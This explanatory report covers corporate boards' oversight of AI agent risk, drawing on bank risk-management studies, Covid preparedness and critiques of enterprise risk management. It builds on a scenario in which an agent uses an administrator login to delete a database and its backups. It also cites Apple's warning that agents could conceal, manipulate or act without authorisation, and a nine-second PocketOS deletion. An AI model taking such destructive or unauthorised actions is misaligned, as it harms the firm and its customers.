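*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that most S&P 500 companies have assigned technology matters such as AI to an existing committee, usually the audit committee. Only 17% have a technology committee. Using an existing committee may work well, but Boeing's Audit Committee also had broad responsibility for risk before the crashes and, according to the complaint, focused mostly on finance. Henderson and Smith also report that 37% of S&P 500 companies now cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. Only 5% of individual directors are listed as having it, so many boards probably rely on one person.

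Survey results are much more positive. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. The survey covers different countries, and executives can make a claim more easily in a survey than in a filing. IBM also sells software for governing AI. The more useful result is that only 37% had a board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

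In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, an association of US directors, more than 62% of directors said their full board set aside time to discuss AI. Protiviti and BoardProspects' *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a lower figure, but for a stricter question. Protiviti is a consultancy with an interest in boards doing more about AI.

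In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 US directors, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Asked to pick up to three AI risks that worried them most, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, and 44% chose large investments without clear returns. Scenario B could fall under the first answer, but directors who chose it may have been thinking of hackers instead.

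### What annual reports say about agents

Far more companies warn investors about AI than disclose that their board oversees it. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The Conference Board (2025) had earlier reported 72%, based on annual reports available by mid-August 2025.

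These counts use a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and ordinary automation, so they don't show how many companies warn about agents. Fortune (2025) lists privacy, false output, competition and bias among the reputational risks that companies mentioned. These are real concerns, but none resembles the deletion of a database.

Some warnings are now more specific. *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate,’ causing unintended consequences* (Herrera, 2026) reports Apple's November 2026 warning that AI agents could access systems without authorisation and cause damage. This is much closer to scenario B than a warning about bias is. It still can't replace a board paper, because directors need to know which system an agent could reach, what the loss would be and what they are being asked to decide.

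### A board paper on scenario B

Debevoise notes that Boeing's records helped the directors' defence because they covered each risk's diagnosis, owner and response. The example firm could produce all of that and still leave out B:

> Risk: errors by AI agents. Diagnosis: occasional misreading of the refund policy. Owner: head of customer service. Response: monthly accuracy checks and a cap on refunds. Status: amber, stable.

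A useful paper would begin with the decision managers want from the board. Here they might ask whether the agents may keep their current access to the database and, if so, with what safeguards. The paper should then cover the following points in two or three pages.

| Part of the paper | What it would contain for scenario B |
|---|---|
| Event and path | An agent finds an administrator login and deletes the database and all backups. Engineers confirmed on a stated date that the login reaches both. |
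| Total loss | $200 million across all departments, against the $150 million the firm can absorb |
| Harm to others | Customers lose records and may be unable to prove payments or claims |
| Probability | Between 0.1% and 5% a year, with 1% as the working figure. This is a judgement, and a year without a deletion hardly narrows it. |
| Disagreement | One engineer put the probability at 5%, with the reason |
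| Insurance | What the policy would pay for one event, and whether it excludes losses caused by AI |
| Changes | Any new model, permission or backup system since the last paper |

The paper also needs options that the board can compare. The costs below are invented, and the probabilities are based on the assumption that whatever deletes the database does not affect the separate backup.

| Option | Extra cost per year | Chance of losing $200 million in a year | Range |
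|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 |
| Keep a separate backup that works nine times in ten | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Keep the backup and rehearse recovery, so that it fails 2% of the time | $250,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Remove every login within the agents' reach that can delete the database | $100,000 in staff time | Not estimated | Depends on whether engineers find every such login |

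As calculated earlier, the separate backup is worth its cost at any probability in the range. The case for moving from the second option to the third is less clear, because it costs another $150,000 a year and reduces expected loss by about $160,000 at the working figure of 1%, but by only about $16,000 if the true probability is 0.1%. The firm couldn't survive the loss, so the directors might reasonably pay for the rehearsals anyway. They could also combine the third and fourth options.

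None of the backups guarantees that an agent failure will cost less than the $75 million limit suggested in the previous section, because the loss is still $200 million if the backup fails. The paper should state this, and the directors should decide whether to accept the remaining chance or pay to reduce it further. The minutes should record their decision and what new information would reopen it. Without that record, the paper could become another routine update. Boeing's 2023 compliance report to directors described a problem with workers wrongly certifying completed steps as "steady" since 2021 and stated that the remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

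Preparing such a paper takes time, and a board can't read one for each of 500 risks. A board that meets six times a year and considers two papers at each meeting can cover 12 events above the threshold annually. A firm with many more such events should probably reduce its agents' permissions before asking the board for longer meetings.

### Questions that expose a weak paper

Directors will often receive something closer to the amber summary than to the full paper. A few questions would reveal what it leaves out.

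| Question | An answer that should worry the board |
|---|---|
| What is the largest loss an agent could cause with the logins it can reach today? | "We have had no serious incidents." |
| Which events above $75 million are not among these ten risks? | "The list shows our highest scores." |
| Who added up the loss across departments? | "Each department rated its own share." |
| Where does the probability come from, and who disagreed with it? | "It came out of the risk workshop." |
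| When did we last restore the whole database from the separate backup? | "Backups run every night." |
| Which single fault would defeat more than one of these controls? | "We have several layers of protection." |
| Who can stop the agents at three in the morning, without asking permission? | "We would convene the incident team." |

All the answers on the right could be true. A firm can have had no incidents, back up its data every night and still have one login that can delete everything. Few directors have AI experience, but they don't need to understand language models to notice this. They need to ask for evidence, such as the date of the last full recovery and the name of the engineer who ran it.

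Questions help less if managers give misleading answers or don't know the truth. According to the complaint in the first Boeing case, the directors heard mostly reassurance, and staff with concerns had no way to reach them. Internal audit at the example firm could test one or two of the answers each year and report the results to the board itself. The firm could also let any engineer who finds a login with access to both the database and the backups report it directly to the chair of the audit committee.

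## Whether stronger risk management reduced losses in past crises

Finding out whether companies with stronger risk management lose less requires comparing many organisations that faced the same shock. Accounts of single disasters such as Macondo or the Boeing crashes don't allow that comparison, though they can show how one company lost sight of a risk. The banking crisis of 2007–08 is the best-studied case, and the Covid-19 pandemic adds evidence about governments and ordinary companies.

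### What the better-performing banks did in 2007

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged risky US home loans into investments called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each into slices. The "super-senior" slice lost money only after the slices below it had lost everything, so rating agencies gave it their highest grade, and some banks kept large amounts of it. These holdings were a tail risk because they paid steady income in most years but could lose enormous sums if house prices fell nationwide.

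The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), by bank supervisors from five countries, compares how eleven large banks and securities firms fared up to the end of 2007. Some firms recognised the growing risk and reduced it, some recognised it but accepted it, and the rest didn't fully recognise it in time.

At the firms that did better, senior managers, risk staff and business heads discussed risks across the whole firm. Some of these firms spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their holdings while that was still affordable. They valued CDOs themselves instead of relying on the rating agencies. Once prices became uncertain, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what the rest was worth.

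Firms that did worse tended to rely on particular risk measures without challenging the assumptions behind them. Super-senior slices had no long price history, so some firms assumed that the slices' prices would move as little as those of top-rated corporate bonds. A firm with no record of agent failures could make a similar mistake by assuming that its agents will make errors at the same rate as its human staff.

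The supervisors knew which firms had lost money before they judged the firms' practices, and it is easy to see good practices in a firm that has done well. They also finished their review in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed. Their follow-up, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), reports that the stress affected nearly all major institutions and that most needed some form of assistance, so doing better than rivals in 2007 did not guarantee that a firm would survive 2008 without help.

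### A larger comparison

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used company filings to score each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score, which they call the Risk Management Index, combines six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole firm
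- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank
- whether that person was among its five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gave more weight to facts that tended to go together, so they didn't have to decide which facts mattered most.

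Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, the average bank's shares fell 4.7% on such days. The table shows how much lower tail risk was when a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between banks.

| Comparison | Difference in tail risk |
|---|---|
| Between banks in 2007 and 2008, using their scores from before the crisis | 10.6% lower |
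| Between banks, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Between different years at the same bank, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% lower |

Even the largest of these effects is modest. It would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, or from $470 million to about $410 million for a bank worth $10 billion. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it, although Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis-year effects.

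The definition of tail risk matters more for scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups. The worst 5% of trading days amount to 12 or 13 days a year, while scenario B is assumed to happen once in a century. A bank could lose less than its rivals on those days and still be exposed to a rare event that would ruin it.

Ruinous losses are so rare that researchers can hardly compare their frequency at firms with and without strong risk management. If strong risk management halved the annual chance of ruin from 1% to 0.5%, a study would need about 4,700 firm-years of records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli would have needed to follow their 72 banks, split into two equal groups, for about 130 years to collect that many records.

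#### Did the risk managers cause the difference?

A cautious bank might hire powerful risk managers and also avoid dangerous loans, and the managers would then get credit for caution the bank already had. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions afterward and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that the crisis did not change their habits.

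To try to rule out this explanation, the researchers compared each bank's tail risk with its index from an earlier year, so that a crisis couldn't have changed the index. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture of caution. In another test, they allowed for the bank's past tail risk, in case a bad year had led it both to cut its risks and to strengthen its risk function.

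Their most ambitious test used an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. For each bank, they used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size, because this should not reflect the bank's own caution, as its own rise might. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk functions more tended to have higher scores themselves, and the part of their scores explained by their peers' rise was also associated with lower tail risk.

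This test is useful but not conclusive. Congress removed some restrictions on banks' activities in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded by entering similar businesses. Their peers' scores could then be linked to their later risk through those businesses rather than through their own risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, and the evidence supports that claim.

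It is less clear what the strong risk functions did. Banks with higher scores at first appeared to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

### Studies that found little or no effect

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined 372 banks, with detailed information on about 85 of the larger ones. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than other banks. The paper's explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth may conflict with a risk officer who wants to restrain it.

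Most of their other measures of risk governance made no significant difference. They tested seven in all, including whether the bank had a risk committee and how often it met. If none of the seven had mattered and the tests were independent, there would have been about a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. They had predicted that the reporting line would matter, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But they had no valid instrumental variable, so they couldn't rule out that more careful banks chose that reporting line.

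Governance usually considered good did not always protect banks in the financial crisis. Beltratti and Stulz found that, among 98 banks around the world, those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse, perhaps because shareholders had wanted the risks. Minton and colleagues found that US banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength. Both can be right if experts on a risk committee restrain risk while experts elsewhere on the board look for profitable ways to take it.

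The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test by requiring US banks above $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those above $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used these requirements as a natural experiment and found no effect of either one on bank risk. One reason to expect this result, according to the paper, is that banks might comply with the requirements but treat them as a nuisance. However, there was no banking crisis in the years after the law, so the study offered little chance to observe the losses that risk officers are supposed to prevent.

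*Risk governance*, another study of US banks after the crisis, found that banks performed better after their boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite. It also linked those practices to tail risk. These findings are also associations, so better-run banks may simply have been more likely to adopt the practices.

### Listing a risk and acting on it

The UK government has published a national risk register since 2008, and pandemic influenza has ranked among the most serious risks from the start. In the 2017 edition, the government warned that an influenza pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill 20,000 to 750,000 people. It expected other new infectious diseases to do far less harm, with several thousand people showing symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was one of those other diseases, and it killed more than 220,000 people in the UK, a toll within the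 range given for influenza.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that preparation had fallen short even for influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had properly updated it. A large rehearsal in 2016, Exercise Cygnus, exposed serious gaps, but much of the work to close them was unfinished when Covid arrived. The government had moved some of the staff and money for that work to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

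The inquiry also criticised how the government assessed the risk. For each danger, planners wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version they thought plausible enough to plan for. For a pandemic they relied on one scenario, an influenza that would spread whatever the government did. They therefore planned mainly for coping with the sick and the dead, and little for stopping the spread through testing, tracing and quarantine. The inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent each one.

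The example firm could repeat this error with scenario B. If it prepared only for a sudden deletion, it would keep a separate backup and rehearse restoring it. But an agent might introduce errors into a few records every day for six months. If the firm overwrote its backup every week, the backup would soon contain the same errors. The firm should therefore write at least one scenario in which losses build slowly and nobody notices.

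A simple comparison of countries' outcomes can make preparation look useless even when it helped. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the UK first and second in the world for preparedness, but both went on to have COVID-19 death rates that were high for rich countries. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths once they adjusted for the age of the population and for unreported deaths.

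The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald searched the annual reports that US companies filed in 2018 and found that fewer than 21% contained any pandemic-related term, although the law requires companies to describe their significant risks. At least four influenza pandemics had occurred since 1918, or about one every 25 years. At that rate, the chance of one in any ten years is about a third. Some of the other companies may have listed pandemics in their internal risk registers, but it is hard to believe that most had a detailed entry.

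These cases involve different failures:

| Case | Was the risk on the list? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that missed the danger in CDOs | Not in time | Managers trusted ratings and old price data |
| Banks that saw the danger and accepted it | Yes | Managers kept the holdings |
| Influenza in the UK register | Yes, near the top | The government left preparations unfinished |
| A new disease such as Covid-19 in the UK register | Yes, as a small event | Planners expected too few deaths |
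| Pandemics in most US annual reports | No | Companies gave investors no warning |

Better ways of searching for risks, such as the fault trees and credential checks described earlier, help a firm that has missed one. But if a firm has listed a risk and done nothing about it, it needs someone with the authority and money to act. For example, more workshops to identify risks wouldn't have finished the work that followed Exercise Cygnus.

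Most large US companies already list AI as a risk, so a missing entry is less likely than one that is too vague to act on or that describes the wrong event, as the UK register did.

### Power's criticism of ERM

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that ERM is flawed in its design as well as its execution. He argues that the protection it offers is limited to certain conditions and "at worst it is illusory". The blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises the design flaws he finds.

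One flaw in ERM is its idea of risk appetite, which it treats as a level that the board chooses and managers keep the firm at. Power thinks a firm's real appetite comes from its people's values, incentives and arguments, and keeps changing. For example, a bank's board could approve a cautious statement while its bonuses rewarded traders for taking more risk.

Power also objects to what he calls the "logic of the audit trail". An auditor or regulator can't easily see whether managers thought hard about a danger, but can check whether they filled in the risk register, signed the form and held the meeting. Firms therefore put their effort into activities that leave evidence, which staff can complete without imagining any disaster that isn't already on the form.

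He also complains that ERM stops at the boundary of the firm. In 2008 losses spread because banks had lent to one another, relied on the same sources of short-term funding and held similar assets. Every bank could be within its own limits while the system was in danger. The same objection applies to a firm that controls its own agents carefully but doesn't know how many of its suppliers depend on the same model.

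Power points to business continuity management as a possible alternative. A firm plans how to keep operating after a disruption, which requires people to trace what each service depends on. The impact tolerances that UK regulators now require work in much the same way.

In early 2009, during the crisis, the Senior Supervisors Group had 20 large financial firms compare their practices with published recommendations. The results support Power's point about auditable process, since the firms were most confident about the practices that are easiest to document. All 20 rated themselves fully in line with the recommendations on governance roles and policies, but only seven did so on identifying concentrations of risk, and only seven on the range of scenarios in their stress tests.

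The supervisors thought even these ratings were too positive, partly because some firms had given themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or partly completed. Several firms also admitted that they had taken different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

### The case for authority

Defenders of ERM can reply that Power describes risk management that lacked authority, and that a risk officer whom a trading desk can ignore will produce little except documents. The Senior Supervisors Group found that people who brought in revenue clearly had more standing than those who controlled risk.

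The bank studies give this reply some support. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one can't explain why some banks did better than others that year. Their index also measures the officer's rank and pay, and how active the board's risk committee is. When they tested the parts separately, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better board oversight, and higher profits mainly with a better-paid risk officer. The risk officer's reporting line, which Aebi and colleagues studied, is another measure of authority.

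Risk departments also differ more than Power's argument implies. The accounting researcher Mikes, who studied two banks in detail and interviewed risk staff at five others, found that some departments focused on measurement while others gave senior managers scenarios and opinions about emerging dangers. Power has since moved some way towards this view. In *Artefacts of risk management*, he says practitioners sometimes resist the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes give in to it.

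The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would expect little benefit from a law that made banks appoint a risk officer without giving the officer authority. The result of the Dodd-Frank study fits that expectation. But authority doesn't help an officer who has the wrong information. At the example firm, a powerful risk officer who relied on the original heat map would have focused on supplier outages, because the map rated the deletion of the database green.

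### Disasters that didn't happen

Power observes in *The everyday life of risk management* that disasters lead to public inquiries and become teaching case studies. Prevented disasters usually do neither, so collections of famous cases are a biased sample.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 firms have a strong risk process, which cuts their annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. In an average year, nine firms with the process and two without it have a disaster. An investigator who studied only those 11 disasters would find that 82% of the firms had a strong process and might conclude that the process was useless. To see the benefit, the investigator would also have to count the firms that had no disaster.

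Inquiries have a related weakness because investigators already know the outcome. They can search thousands of documents for warnings and will usually find some, but they rarely check how many similar warnings there were at firms that avoided serious losses.

Careless firms can benefit from the same bias. A firm with a 1% annual chance of ruin will probably survive for many years while saving what its competitors spend on safeguards. Before the crisis, a bank with large CDO holdings could look better managed than one that had turned down the income from them.

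It can be hard to tell whether precautions prevented a disaster, even when everyone remembers the danger. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded, but others pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had prepared less, also had few serious problems.

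### What could apply to AI agents

The evidence from banks on risk managers' authority probably applies to agents too, because the head of a department that saves money by using agents has a reason to play down their risks, much as a trading desk did. The example firm could let its chief risk officer withdraw an agent's permissions and report directly to the board when a manager objects. It should also check suppliers' safety ratings for itself, as the better banks did with rating agencies' grades, because neither kind of rating measures the risk to the particular firm using it.

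The size of these effects can't be applied to AI agents. The 13% figure describes falls in bank shares on a dozen days a year, so it can't be used to estimate how much a stronger risk function would reduce the chance of a fatal agent failure. Some of the mechanism may not apply either. Strong risk managers were supposed to restrain people who took risks deliberately for bonuses, but an agent that deletes a database may do so by mistake, without anyone at the firm having chosen to run the risk.

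Losses from AI agents can also happen much faster. The banks that spotted trouble in mid-2006 had up to a year to sell, so a risk officer who won the argument after several months could still save the bank. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A risk officer's authority over agents is therefore useful mainly before deployment and whenever somebody changes the agents' permissions.

Agents are easier to study than banks in one respect, because software can record near misses. In the fault tree used earlier, about one deletion attempt a year gets past the first safeguard at the example firm, which is 100 times as often as a deletion occurs. If stronger risk management halved the number of these near misses, researchers could expect to detect the difference with one year of logs from about 47 firms in each group, instead of the 4,700 needed to detect a halving of deletions. They would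 need more firms in practice, because firms differ in other ways, and the logs would still not reveal a login that defeats every safeguard at once. Firms would also have to record near misses in the same way and share them, as banks already do with their losses.
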